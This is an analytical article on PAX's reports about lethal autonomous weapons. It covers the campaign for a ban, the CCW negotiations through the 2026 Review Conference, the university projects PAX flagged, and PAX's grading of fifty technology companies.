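# PAX's reports on killer robots and the companies that could build them, 2014 to 2021

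## PAX, the campaign for a ban and the series of reports

PAX is a Dutch peace organisation based in Utrecht. Between 2014 and 2021 it published a series of reports about weapons that can select and attack targets without meaningful human control, which campaigners call killer robots. PAX wants states to ban them by treaty. The first report set out the case for a ban, and most of the later ones looked at the governments, technology firms, arms producers and universities that might build such weapons.

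PAX was still called IKV Pax Christi when its disarmament staff, who were already campaigning for the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, turned to drones. In *Does Unmanned Make Unacceptable?*, Oudes and Zwijnenburg (2011) asked whether drones and ground robots protect civilians in war zones or put them in greater danger. By their figures, the number of ground robots in the field rose from 150 in 2004 to 12,000 in 2008. People still steered these machines by remote control, and robots that decide for themselves were at the research stage.

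Autonomy moved to the centre of the debate in November 2012, when Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*. PAX then helped to found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which was launched in London in April 2013 with Human Rights Watch as its coordinator (Human Rights Watch, *Shaking the Foundations*). The coalition wants a pre-emptive ban on the development, production and use of these weapons, before armies field them. PAX's *10 reasons to ban killer robots*, a short paper from late 2017 or soon after, lists 61 member organisations in 26 countries. By November 2019 the coalition had 129 in 60 countries, according to *Slippery Slope* (Slijper, 2019).

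### What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon

PAX's definition shifted a little over the years. Ekelhof and Struyk (2014), in *Deadly Decisions*, wrote of "fully autonomous weapons", which "can select and engage targets without human intervention". The 2019 reports use the term lethal autonomous weapon for a weapon that can select and attack individual targets without meaningful human control. Ekelhof and Struyk themselves explained the earlier wording in terms of meaningful human control, but the two tests differ slightly. An operator who has two seconds to approve a target picked by a computer, with no other information, has intervened but may not have had meaningful control.

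PAX wants the law to require meaningful human control, which means that a person must have a real say in selecting and attacking each target. In military shorthand, a person "in the loop" must approve each attack, while a person "on the loop" watches and can stop it. Neither term specifies how much time or information the person needs, and states have argued about what meaningful human control requires since they began discussing it.

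Some weapons already in service are hard to classify. The American Phalanx gun detects incoming missiles and fires at them automatically. Ekelhof and Struyk described human oversight of such defensive systems as minimal, "if it exists at all", but still did not count them as fully autonomous weapons, because they often work in a structured environment. They gave as an example the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry robot in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. The distinction is sensible in practice, since a gun used only against missiles over open water has few chances to kill a bystander. However, it is not in the definition, and it fits the SGR-A1 poorly because that robot detects people.

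Five years later, *State of AI* (Slijper, Beck and Kayser, 2019) described the same robot in more detail. It carries a machine gun and a grenade launcher, and it has two modes. People stay involved in the supervised mode, while in the unsupervised mode the robot tracks intruders and eventually fires without further human action. Read literally, PAX's definition covers the unsupervised mode. Another South Korean gun turret, the Super aEgis II, also originally had an automatic firing system, but its customers asked for safeguards. An operator must now enter a password and then give a manual command before it shoots. An engineer at the manufacturer told the BBC that automatic fire had posed no technical problem, and that customers were afraid the gun would make a mistake.

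So control can depend on a setting, or on what a buyer asks for, as much as on the kind of machine. A treaty would therefore have to regulate how armies use weapons as well as which weapons they own, and whether killer robots "do not exist yet", as PAX's 2014 publicity claimed, depends on how one reads the definition. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, lists many air defence systems, robotic sentry weapons and loitering weapons "with autonomous engagement". Some governments define autonomous weapons much more narrowly. Slijper and colleagues cite a British definition under which an autonomous system must understand "higher level intent and direction", and a French one that requires a total absence of human supervision from the moment of activation. Under definitions like these, a ban would not cover the weapons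 now in service.

### The talks in Geneva

States discuss killer robots mainly under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty of the early 1980s to which they add protocols on particular weapons. Campaigners often cite the fourth protocol, which banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had fielded them. The convention's meetings decide by consensus, so a single objecting state can block a decision.

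*Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2014), the Campaign's own account, describes how quickly the subject reached the CCW. In May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented a report on lethal robots to the Human Rights Council. Several of the states that replied, including France, Britain and the United States, wanted the CCW to take up the matter. On 15 November 2013 the CCW's annual meeting agreed to hold four days of informal talks the following May, with a mandate to "discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this area. The mandate did not commit any state to negotiate, which probably explains why none blocked it.

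More than eighty governments came to Geneva for that first meeting, from 13 to 16 May 2014. Two more informal meetings followed in April 2015 and April 2016, and a formal group of governmental experts took over in 2017. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin follow its work up to 2019 in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. The group drew up ten "possible" guiding principles in 2018. In 2019 it dropped the word "possible" and added an eleventh, on the interaction between humans and machines. Under these principles, the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, and humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them.

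States agreed on this much because the principles left the hard question open. Most delegations spoke of "human control". The United States preferred "human judgement", the wording of its own military directive, and at its insistence the group removed "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from its 2019 final report. States also disagreed about how long to meet in 2019. According to Slijper and colleagues, Russia wanted five days and others wanted ten. States settled on seven, and the chair then added three days of informal sessions to make up the difference.

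The pandemic disrupted the 2020 sessions. Eight years of talks had produced eleven non-binding principles by December 2021, when the convention's Sixth Review Conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. States agreed only that the expert group should keep meeting.

### The reports and their dates

Miriam Struyk, who ran PAX's disarmament programme, and Merel Ekelhof, a law student and former PAX intern, wrote PAX's first report, *Deadly Decisions*, with these talks in view. It was meant mainly for diplomats and officials. In *Stop killer robots while we still can*, PAX announced that the report would come out on 26 February 2014, at the Campaign's annual conference in London, and said it hoped the report would feed into the Geneva meeting in May. At a side event during that meeting, on 15 May, Struyk went through the report's eight objections to killer robots and told the audience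 that copies were at the back of the room (Struyk 2014, *Side event Killer Robots at CCW*).

Of the shorter papers that followed, only *10 reasons to ban killer robots* adds arguments. Most of its ten reasons repeat the earlier objections. The new ones are that autonomous weapons on opposing sides could react to each other faster than people can follow and escalate a conflict by accident, and that a handful of people could launch a very large number of them. PAX also warned that self-learning weapons could behave unpredictably.

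In 2019 PAX turned its attention to those who might build the weapons. Its project Reprogramming War consists of four reports. According to PAX's *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and the tech sector*, the project aims to raise awareness in the private sector and work towards company policies that would keep the sector's products out of such weapons.

*State of AI*, on governments, is dated April 2019, and the Campaign lists it under 8 May. Both dates fall between the expert group's March and August sessions. *Don't be evil?*, a survey of fifty technology companies by the same three authors and Maaike Beenes, came out on 19 August 2019, as Gronlund (2019) confirms in *New Report*. The expert group met in Geneva on the next two days. *Slippery Slope*, Slijper's survey of fifty arms producers, is from November 2019, the month in which the CCW's annual meeting adopted the eleven principles.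 The report on universities followed in February 2020. It was written for students and academic staff, and no CCW session took place around that time. A further report, on examples of existing weapons, appeared in 2021.

PAX's website gives different dates for these reports from the ones printed in them, and the printed dates are the reliable ones. The web page for PAX's *Deadly Decisions* (2014) is dated 29 November 2014, nine months after the London conference. The pages for *Slippery Slope* and the universities report are both dated 29 November 2020. So is the page for PAX's *Does unmanned make unacceptable?* (2011), although the report's cover is dated May 2011.

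### Seven governments and an arms race

*State of AI* covers the United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and South Korea. For each country, Slijper and colleagues reviewed public sources on its AI policy, military projects, dealings with companies and universities, and position at the UN. They concluded that there were "clear signs of the start of an AI arms race" because all seven states had made AI part of their military strategy, spending was rising, and officials kept talking about the danger of falling behind.

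The chapters on policy and rhetoric support this reasonably well. China had made the fusion of civilian and military research a national strategy, to the point where the two were hard to tell apart, and Russia was building a town for military innovation. The evidence on money is thinner and relies on one American figure, a pledge of two billion dollars over five years through the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. Slijper and colleagues describe this as money for AI in weaponry, but the DARPA announcement they quote mentions only a "next wave of AI technologies". A race in military AI is also not the same as a race for autonomous weapons, since armies also use AI for navigation or for sorting drone footage. Slijper and colleagues drew no conclusions about how autonomous any given weapon was, because so much technical information is secret.

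Only the United States had an official policy on autonomous weapons, a 2012 Pentagon directive. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force without defining them, and three senior officials can approve systems that fall outside its limits. At the UN, most of the seven states said existing law was enough. China said it wanted a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them, and France proposed a political declaration instead of a treaty. The report's conclusions name France as the only state to consider ethics in its national AI strategy, but the chapter on South Korea contradicts this by mentioning a 2016 government strategy that also refers to establishing ethics for AI.

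Slijper and colleagues asked states for an immediate moratorium on developing, producing and using lethal autonomous weapons, for work towards a binding treaty, and for confidence-building measures to calm fears about what rivals are doing. They argued that nobody wins an arms race in these weapons, because the technology will spread and any advantage will be brief. A state might still want a brief advantage if it fears that a rival would otherwise get it first. The confidence-building measures are meant to address that fear, which is also why Slijper and colleagues wanted common rules and did not ask any one state to hold back alone. They also asked companies to promise not to contribute to these weapons and to write the promise into their internal rules.

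### Universities

*Conflicted intelligence* (Beck, Beenes and Kayser, 2020), the fourth report, opens with a successful boycott. In February 2018 the South Korean university KAIST opened a joint research centre with the arms producer Hanwha Systems to develop AI for weapons. More than fifty AI and robotics researchers, organised by the Australian professor Toby Walsh, announced that they would boycott KAIST until it gave assurances about meaningful human control. KAIST said publicly that it would not develop autonomous weapons, the researchers called off the boycott, and the university later adopted a code of ethics for AI. Beck, Beenes and Kayser concluded that universities can help create autonomous weapons and that scientists can help stop them.

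They then looked for other projects of concern. A project qualified if it combined relevant technology, such as sensors or software for tracking targets, with close military collaboration. That is a wide net, and Beck and colleagues said themselves that work with the military is not always a problem. They picked out three cases:

- The University of Queensland and the University of New South Wales in Canberra had nine million Australian dollars from their defence department to study how autonomous weapons could behave ethically. Beck and colleagues objected that the project appears to legitimise the weapons.
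- Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh hosted the US Army's AI task force, which was developing software to find targets in drone footage. It had spent 172 million dollars of direct Pentagon funding in a single year.
- Imperial College London had written flight control software for an experimental drone called Demon and housed an office of the British government's defence accelerator. It declined to give the research group Drone Wars UK further details of its defence work.

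None of the three was building a lethal autonomous weapon, as far as the report shows, and the case against Imperial rests partly on what Drone Wars UK thought likely. The cases are better evidence of a gap in oversight. Researchers may not know where their work will end up, and critics on campus at Carnegie Mellon complained that they knew too little about the university's work for the Army.

Kyoto University had already decided in 2018 to do no military research, and some twenty German universities had signed "civil clauses" making the same commitment, although North Rhine-Westphalia passed a law in 2019 that let its universities resume such work. Beck and colleagues recommended a narrower policy, under which universities would publicly commit to staying out of work on lethal autonomous weapons. They also recommended that universities have an ethics committee assess each new project, make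 sure researchers know what their technology is for, and add clauses to their contracts, especially those with defence ministries and arms producers, forbidding use of the results in such weapons.

PAX published an action kit for students alongside the report and planned debates in more than ten countries. The Campaign continued this work in Britain, where it later examined thirteen universities and identified 65 research programmes whose results could be used in autonomous weapons, according to Scientists for Global Responsibility.

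## The 2014 case for a ban and how states responded

Ekelhof and Struyk began *Deadly Decisions* with what armies hope to gain from fully autonomous weapons. Such weapons would need fewer people, keep soldiers out of danger and react faster. They could also work in caves, under water or wherever an enemy jams radio links. Ekelhof and Struyk then raised eight objections to them. The ones about distinction and proportionality concern what machines cannot do, so improving the machines could in principle resolve them. The objection that machines should never decide to kill people would apply however capable the machines became. The others concern responsibility, politics and the spread of weapons.

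### Killing without a heart

Ekelhof and Struyk took their central question from Christof Heyns, the UN rapporteur. Heyns assumed for the sake of argument that robots could obey the laws of war and would save lives on average, then asked "whether it is not inherently wrong to let autonomous machines decide" whom to kill and when. If it is wrong, he argued, no level of technical competence can justify using them.

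Ekelhof and Struyk thought it was wrong to let robots make life-and-death decisions. Their main reason, also from Heyns, was that such decisions require compassion and intuition, which people may have and robots do not. As evidence, they pointed to soldiers in Syria who deserted when the state ordered them to kill civilians, and to research on soldiers' reluctance to kill.

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin drew the opposite conclusion from soldiers' emotions. He argued that fear, anger and the wish for revenge lead to war crimes, and that a robot has none of them. A robot also has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until its target is confirmed. In his view, a robot would not have to be perfect, only better than soldiers. Ekelhof and Struyk replied that a commander can still use a robot out of anger, and that emotions restrain cruelty as well as cause it. Both points are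 fair, but they do not show whether emotions cause more cruelty than they restrain. They are also about consequences, and Heyns had already granted, for the sake of argument, that the robots would save lives, so evidence about deserters cannot settle his question.

Ekelhof and Struyk made a better argument for inherent wrongness in a later chapter, where they wrote that robots treat the opponent "as an object rather than as a human being demanding respect". On this view, a person's death in war should at least follow from someone's judgement that this person may be killed. One can object that killing people with artillery shows them no respect either, and that gunners often never see whom they hit. So the argument depends on whether a gunner who fires at a chosen place has made a judgement about the people there, in a way that someone who launches an autonomous weapon has not. Ekelhof and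 Struyk did not discuss this.

Ekelhof and Struyk also argued that pursuing a weapon to which citizens object so strongly should count as a violation of international law. Under the Martens Clause, an old rule of the laws of war, the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" protect people in cases that no treaty covers. In a 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, most American respondents opposed killer robots, and those with a military background disapproved most.

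This is the weakest step in the chapter. A survey in one country is weak evidence of the world's conscience, and the answers depend on the question. The political scientist Michael Horowitz found in experiments published in 2016 that Americans became more willing to accept autonomous weapons when told that the weapons would protect American troops or that other countries were developing them. Lawyers also disagree about whether the clause can outlaw a weapon by itself or only helps to interpret other rules. States banned blinding lasers by treaty, which they would hardly have needed to do if public revulsion were enough. *Rolling text* (2025), the December draft by the CCW's group of governmental experts (GGE on LAWS), has the clause in one paragraph and the prohibitions elsewhere. The clause is a good reason to negotiate a treaty, but poor evidence that the weapons are already illegal.

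### Distinction and proportionality

The principle of distinction requires armies to attack only combatants and military objects. Ekelhof and Struyk argued that this had become harder because insurgents hide among civilians. A weapon would have to understand its surroundings and the intentions of the people in them, and they thought computers could not do this. They cited the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which in 2011 called the task "a monumental programming challenge that may well prove impossible". They also cited Noel Sharkey, a British professor of robotics and a leading campaigner, who told a parliamentary briefing in 2013 that machine vision could just about tell a human from a car, but not from a statue or a dog on its hind legs. Some laboratory systems could recognise faces, but not those of moving people in real time.

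Those claims are out of date. Ordinary cameras and phones now detect and follow moving people, and face recognition works on live video. Sharkey's 2012 prediction that machines might, within fifty years, manage limited discrimination in narrow circumstances was also much too cautious. Arkin's 2009 guess that machines might match human discrimination within twenty years has held up better, although nobody has shown that a machine can do this in combat.

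The legal argument still holds in a narrower form, because a weapon that can recognise a person must also judge whether the law protects them. The law protects a soldier who is wounded or surrendering, and a farmer who carries a rifle. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) no longer relies on the limits of programming. The ICRC found it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It saw much less risk in attacks on things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. A tank remains a military object, whereas a civilian bus that has carried troops may be back in civilian use by the time of the strike. The argument therefore supports a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but not on all autonomous weapons.

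Proportionality forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military gain. Ekelhof and Struyk pointed out that the law provides no formula, and that courts ask what a reasonable person would have done. A small change, such as a soldier raising his hands, can alter what the law requires. They wrote that it was difficult to determine whether robots would ever be capable of applying proportionality, but then concluded that machines "will be incapable of applying the rule", since no programmer can foresee every case.

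The argument about foreseeing every case is also weaker now, because programs learn from examples and do not need a written rule for each situation. But it is often hard to tell why a program that learned this way reached its result, or how it will behave in a new setting.

Ekelhof and Struyk quoted Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US Naval War College, on how hard the proportionality rule is to apply. Schmitt did not share their conclusion. In 2013 he and Jeffrey Thurnher, an American military lawyer, argued that a commander could decide in advance how much harm to civilians a given target could justify, and the machine would estimate the likely harm with methods that armies already use. This is plausible for a strike a few minutes after launch, but less so for a weapon that searches a town for hours, because the target's value and the number of civilians nearby may both change in that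 time.

### Who would be responsible

If a fully autonomous weapon kills civilians unlawfully, someone should answer for it. Ekelhof and Struyk considered four candidates and rejected each:

- **The robot.** They began from a claim by the philosopher Robert Sparrow that an autonomous agent's actions originate in the agent itself, so nobody else is responsible for them. But punishing a robot is pointless. Sharkey compared it to threatening a washing machine. It would not satisfy the victims either, and the military could use the robot as an excuse.
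- **The programmer.** Teams write programs of millions of lines, and no member knows the whole. Parts of the program may interact in ways that nobody tested, especially when the robot meets an enemy robot whose program is secret.
- **The manufacturer.** Many firms supply the parts. The firm that assembles them can answer for faulty assembly, but it cannot predict what the robot will do, and it can protect itself by telling the buyer about the robot's limits. Sparrow thought that blaming programmers or manufacturers would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
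- **The commander.** Once the weapon selects its own targets, no commander is instructing it. It can also fail in ways that no test revealed, or an enemy can hack it.

They concluded that it would be "impossible to hold anyone sufficiently accountable".

The argument uses "autonomous" in two senses. Ekelhof and Struyk treated the robot like a grown-up child who makes its own choices when they cleared the programmer and the manufacturer of responsibility, but like a washing machine when they cleared the robot itself. If the robot is like a washing machine, its actions do not originate in it in Sparrow's sense, and the people who built and used it could still be responsible.

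The commander is the most obvious person to hold responsible. Schmitt and Thurnher argued that someone always decides to send the weapon out, and that this person is responsible if he knew, or should have known, that it would attack unlawfully. Ekelhof and Struyk came close to accepting this when they warned that a commander could use killer robots out of revenge.

This reply deals with reckless or malicious commanders but is weaker on honest mistakes. War crimes usually require intent or knowledge, so a commander who had good reason to trust the weapon would probably not be convicted if it killed a crowd of civilians. The same is true today when a missile goes astray, but autonomous weapons would make such cases more common because they leave more of the attack to the machine. Ekelhof and Struyk showed that responsibility becomes harder to establish, which is a weaker claim than the one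 they made.

PAX's one example also fits the weaker claim. In December 2013 an American drone killed at least thirteen people travelling to a wedding in Yemen, and a military official said the drone had mistaken them for an al-Qaeda convoy. People were flying the drone by remote control, so officials can shift blame to a machine even when a person controls it.

States have since sided with Schmitt and Thurnher. Under the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", and states must ensure individual accountability through a human chain of command. But if the law finds no one guilty, this declaration does not change that. Another rule in the draft may help more, because it prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. A commander who used such a weapon would be at fault for using it,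 whatever it then did.

### Easier wars, secrecy and proliferation

Ekelhof and Struyk objected that killer robots would lower the threshold for war. Dead soldiers, grieving families and veterans' stories restrain governments because they lose politicians votes, as the two illustrated with Vietnam and Iraq. If robots did the fighting, they argued, the public would stop noticing, parliaments would debate less, and wars would become easier to start and to prolong. They quoted the novelist Daniel Suarez, who feared that power would pass into very few hands because so few people would be needed to fight.

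Most of this applies equally to remotely controlled robots. A government that sends remotely piloted drones loses no pilots, and a law requiring a person to approve every attack would not change that. Suarez's point is the exception, because autonomy reduces the number of people who have to agree to fight. Armies also have a duty to protect their own soldiers, as Ekelhof and Struyk accepted. An objection to everything that makes war safer for one side would also apply to body armour.

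International law requires states to review new weapons, but few had a procedure for doing so, and none has to publish the results. Ekelhof and Struyk illustrated the transparency problem well with the Predator drone. American military lawyers approved it for surveillance. When the air force armed it with Hellfire missiles, the lawyers decided it needed no new review because they had already approved each part separately. Ekelhof and Struyk feared that developers could likewise perfect an autonomous system and arm it only at the end. They also expected very small weapons to allow attacks a government could deny. In its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS addressed the problem with reviews by saying that states should review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon selects and engages targets. But the draft only encourages states to exchange information about their reviews, and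 does not oblige them to publish anything.

Under "unanticipated consequences", Ekelhof and Struyk argued that killer robots would terrify people and make them hate the state that sent them. Enemies who could not reach its soldiers might attack its civilians instead. The evidence again comes from drones. A 2012 study by law clinics at Stanford and New York University described anxiety and trauma among people in Pakistan living under American drones. In Yemen, al-Qaeda grew from 200 or 300 members to more than 1,000 after drone strikes began in 2009. But an uprising in 2011 also weakened Yemen's government, so the strikes were at most one cause. These drones were also remotely piloted, so the evidence cannot show that autonomy would make matters worse.

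The chapter on proliferation contradicts itself. Ekelhof and Struyk called fully autonomous weapons "relatively cheap and easy to copy" and cited an estimate that one could cost as little as £250. They also wrote that advanced versions were beyond the capabilities of rogue states and terrorist groups, who would have to make do with something like a sentry gun that shoots at anyone who approaches. Their view that copying a weapon would be much easier than inventing it partly reconciles these claims. If so, the danger comes mainly from the states that develop the weapons first, and a ban on development makes sense even though terrorists would ignore it. But this argument depends on how easy copying is, and they gave little evidence for that. Their example of a weapon in the wrong hands was a Hezbollah drone that hit an Israeli ship in 2006, but this came from an early press report that proved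 wrong. An anti-ship missile had hit the ship.

PAX added that states usually agree to control a weapon only after they have it, as happened with nuclear arms, and then mainly to keep others from getting it. Later negotiations partly support this, since the states most opposed to a treaty have been among those developing the weapons.

### From discussion to drafting

After the Sixth Review Conference of 2021, the CCW's experts kept meeting without a mandate to draft anything. In November 2023 the convention's members asked them to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) describes how the Netherlands, which chaired the group, presented a draft in 2024 and kept revising it.

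Many governments meanwhile turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution and no state has a veto. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, asking the Secretary-General to collect states' views. A second passed in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3 and led to consultations in New York in May 2025. Russia voted against both. The Assembly adopted another resolution later in 2025. None of the resolutions is binding.

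The draft of December 2025 shows what states could provisionally accept. In it, the GGE on LAWS defined a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. A system still counts if a person has set the parameters of the target. This definition is close to PAX's from 2014 and wider than the one PAX used in 2019. The draft prohibits using such weapons only if they cannot comply with the laws of war, in which case their use would be illegal anyway. It does not ban them as a class.

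The more useful part of the draft concerns "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase that combines the American wording with everyone else's. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without a human, including through machine learning, and it should either disable itself or let people switch it off in time. These measures would put real limits on a commander, but a person would set the limits of the operation without having to approve each attack, so the draft falls short of PAX's demand for a real say over every target.

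The December draft also included a request for states to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to military objects, but by July 2026 the text no longer included this limit. The ICRC wanted the limit restored and narrowed to objects that are military by nature, along with a ban on weapons that target people. It still considered the draft good enough to start negotiations.

By 4 September 2026, 76 states had said they wanted to negotiate on the basis of the text. Of these, 70 belonged to the CCW, a majority of its members. Automated Decision Research, which monitors the talks for the Campaign, also counted 130 states that supported a legally binding instrument in general. The 26 most active states at the March 2026 session were more evenly divided, as 13 supported a binding instrument, 8 did not and 5 had not declared a position.

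The group agreed on a final text that weekend. The Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 countries had agreed to it, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), which also reported that the text was not yet public. The convention has 128 members in total, so the figure means only that no state objected. The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) called the text non-binding, though diplomats and arms control experts considered it the most substantial progress in more than a decade. The director of Stop Killer Robots, as the Campaign now calls itself, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text. Lex International, a Geneva group that supports a treaty, also named India and Israel as opponents of negotiations.

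The Seventh Review Conference in November 2026 had to decide what to do next. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 governments in favour of binding rules. But the convention works by consensus, and Russia blocked formal negotiations (Stanciuc, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, 2026). In the early hours of 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

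Participants described the result very differently. In The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026), the chair, Julien Thöni, said that states would start drafting an international instrument. The UN's disarmament chief called the result a significant achievement, while Stop Killer Robots lamented a "watered-down mandate". The result goes further than the one in 2021, when states agreed only to keep meeting, but Russia or any other member can still block the accord in 2028. Willing states avoided this problem with the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions by negotiating them outside the CCW, though they had to do without several major military powers. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons must now choose whether to do the same.

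### PAX's three demands

Ekelhof and Struyk ended by demanding that states ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons by treaty, adopt a moratorium until the treaty was negotiated, and develop national policies on the subject, including work on concepts such as meaningful human control.

There is no treaty, and PAX no longer asks for quite the same one. In a 2026 report with the campaign group Privacy International, it calls for a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and sets rules for the others. The change makes sense because a ban on every weapon that selects and engages targets without human intervention would, read literally, cover guns that shoot down missiles. The new approach can treat those guns differently from drones that hunt people. It also fits what survives of the argument from distinction, which is much stronger for attacks on people than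 for attacks on tanks. The disadvantage is that states will argue about which weapons to prohibit and which to regulate.

States never agreed on a moratorium, although the idea had support beyond the campaign. Arkin preferred a moratorium to a ban because it would leave time to find out whether robots could comply with the law. Geo News reported that by September 2026 countries were developing and using weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. According to ABC News, activists knew of only a few cases of such drones in conflict zones, and the drones had not yet spread widely. A ban before any army has the weapons, as proposed in 2014, is therefore no longer possible.

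States went furthest towards meeting the third demand, at least in writing. The United States kept its requirement for human judgement when it revised its directive in 2023. Governments that had argued for years over whether to write "control" or "judgement" accepted both words in the Geneva draft, along with a list of measures specifying what they require. In the December 2025 version, most of those measures are worded as things that states "should" do.

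## How PAX graded fifty technology companies

By 2019 PAX was asking companies as well as states to rule out lethal autonomous weapons. Armies were turning to civilian firms for AI, and most of the technology involved is dual-use, with both civilian and military applications. Microsoft, for example, designed its HoloLens goggles for technicians, doctors and gamers, but in 2018 it won a $480 million contract to supply the US military with 100,000 headsets for training and combat. PAX used this case in *Don't Be Evil* (Clingendael Spectator, 2019) to show how a company could contribute to killer robots without meaning to.

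Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian maker of unmanned vehicles, had already pledged in August 2014 not to build killer robots, though it kept supplying military customers with robots for other uses. In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, published a pledge never to develop, produce or use lethal autonomous weapons. More than 240 companies and organisations and 3,200 individuals had signed it by September 2019.

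Google changed its policy because its staff protested. It was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to interpret video images, which could help a weapon find targets. *Few Tech Firms Limit Autonomous Weapons* (Klare, 2019) reports that thousands of employees signed an open letter in April 2018 saying that Google "should not be in the business of war" and calling on it to cancel the work. In June Google decided not to renew the contract. It also published AI principles, promising not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury. Maven continued without Google. Two of the companies that PAX later surveyed, Anduril and Clarifai, also worked on it.

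### Choosing and questioning the companies

PAX's *Don't be evil?*, which takes its title from Google's former motto, profiles fifty companies from twelve countries. Twenty were American, nine Chinese and six Israeli. PAX sorted them into six groups: big tech, hardware, AI software and system integration, pattern recognition, autonomous (swarming) aerial systems, and ground robots. PAX chose companies that worked on technology that could be relevant to autonomous weapons, so the share of companies in each grade can't be generalized to the whole industry.

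PAX sent each company a short questionnaire about its current activities and its policies on lethal autonomous weapons, and combined the answers with its own research in public sources. At least eleven companies replied, counting only those whose answers PAX or Gronlund quoted or described. Many others did not, including Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir, which PAX had asked repeatedly.

PAX then applied three criteria:

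- whether the company was developing technology that could be relevant to lethal autonomous weapons
- whether it worked on relevant military projects
- whether it had committed itself not to contribute to the development of these weapons

PAX based each grade on both the company's military work and its answer. A company was of high concern if it did military or security work with relevant technology and gave no meaningful answer. It was of medium concern if it did such work but answered that it was not working on lethal autonomous weapons, or if PAX knew of no military work and the company did not answer. To be graded best practice, a company had to explain a policy that would keep its technology out of these weapons.

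| | No meaningful answer | Answer without a policy | Explained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Known military or security work** | High concern (Oracle) | Medium concern (IBM) | Best practice (General Robotics) |
| **No known military work** | Medium concern (Apple) | Medium concern (Percepto) | Best practice (VisionLabs) |

The rule did not mention companies with no known military work that answered without describing a policy. Percepto, an Israeli maker of industrial patrol drones, was one of them. It replied that lethal weapons were "completely out of the scope of our work", and PAX graded it medium.

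### Seven good examples and the evidence against the rest

PAX rated seven companies as best practice, 22 as medium concern and 21 as high concern. The best practice companies were Google, the Japanese technology group SoftBank, the Russian face recognition company VisionLabs, the British drone developer Animal Dynamics, the American mapping company Hivemapper, and the Israeli companies Arbe Robotics and General Robotics.

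These companies' policies varied in strength. VisionLabs said its contracts prohibited military use and that it monitored what its partners built. Google told PAX that it had set up a formal review of new projects and carried out more than a hundred reviews. Animal Dynamics referred to its company charter and its relationship with Oxford University, and promised not to weaponise its products. Arbe, which makes technology for cars, said only that it "will sign agreements with customers" to rule out military use. In the part of the reply that Gronlund quoted, Hivemapper's founder expressed a wish for a world where humans are responsible for all lethal decisions, more than a company policy.

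SoftBank said it did not intend to develop technology that could be used for military purposes. At the time it owned Boston Dynamics, the best-known maker of walking robots. In 2021 it sold control of the company to Hyundai, which was not bound by SoftBank's statement.

The evidence against Amazon and Microsoft was mainly about cloud computing. Both were bidding for JEDI, a $10 billion contract for a computing network that would connect the Pentagon with soldiers on the ground. The Pentagon official in charge had said the programme was "truly about increasing the lethality of our department". Microsoft also had the HoloLens contract, and its position on autonomous weapons was unclear. Amazon sold face recognition to the police, and its chief executive had warned that the country would be in trouble if big technology companies refused to work with the Pentagon. This evidence shows that both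 companies were willing to work with the military, but not that either was helping a weapon to choose its own targets.

The case against Intel was weaker. The Pentagon's research agency DARPA had selected Intel in 2017 to help develop a computing platform for handling data, and Intel had invested heavily in drones. Palantir, a data analysis company, had won an army contract worth more than $800 million for a system that soldiers use to analyse information in combat zones. Such a system can influence whom an army attacks, although people still make the decision.

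Anduril's work came much closer to what worried PAX. Soldiers can use its Lattice system to view the front line, identify targets and direct unmanned vehicles into combat. The company also supported closer ties between the technology industry and the Pentagon.

### What a reply could change

A company's grade could depend heavily on whether it answered PAX, as IBM and Oracle show. Both had bid for JEDI and failed to qualify. IBM had a long history of military contracts, had built supercomputers for nuclear weapons research, and was doing research on military intelligence for the US Marine Corps. It told PAX that it was not currently developing lethal autonomous weapons, and PAX graded it medium. Oracle gave no meaningful answer, and PAX graded it high.

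PAX would have rated IBM high concern for the same military work if the company had ignored the questionnaire. Oracle could have reached medium concern with one sentence denying that it was developing weapons. PAX would have learned little from it, because the survey was about technology that might end up in someone else's weapon, and a component supplier can truthfully say that it isn't developing weapons.

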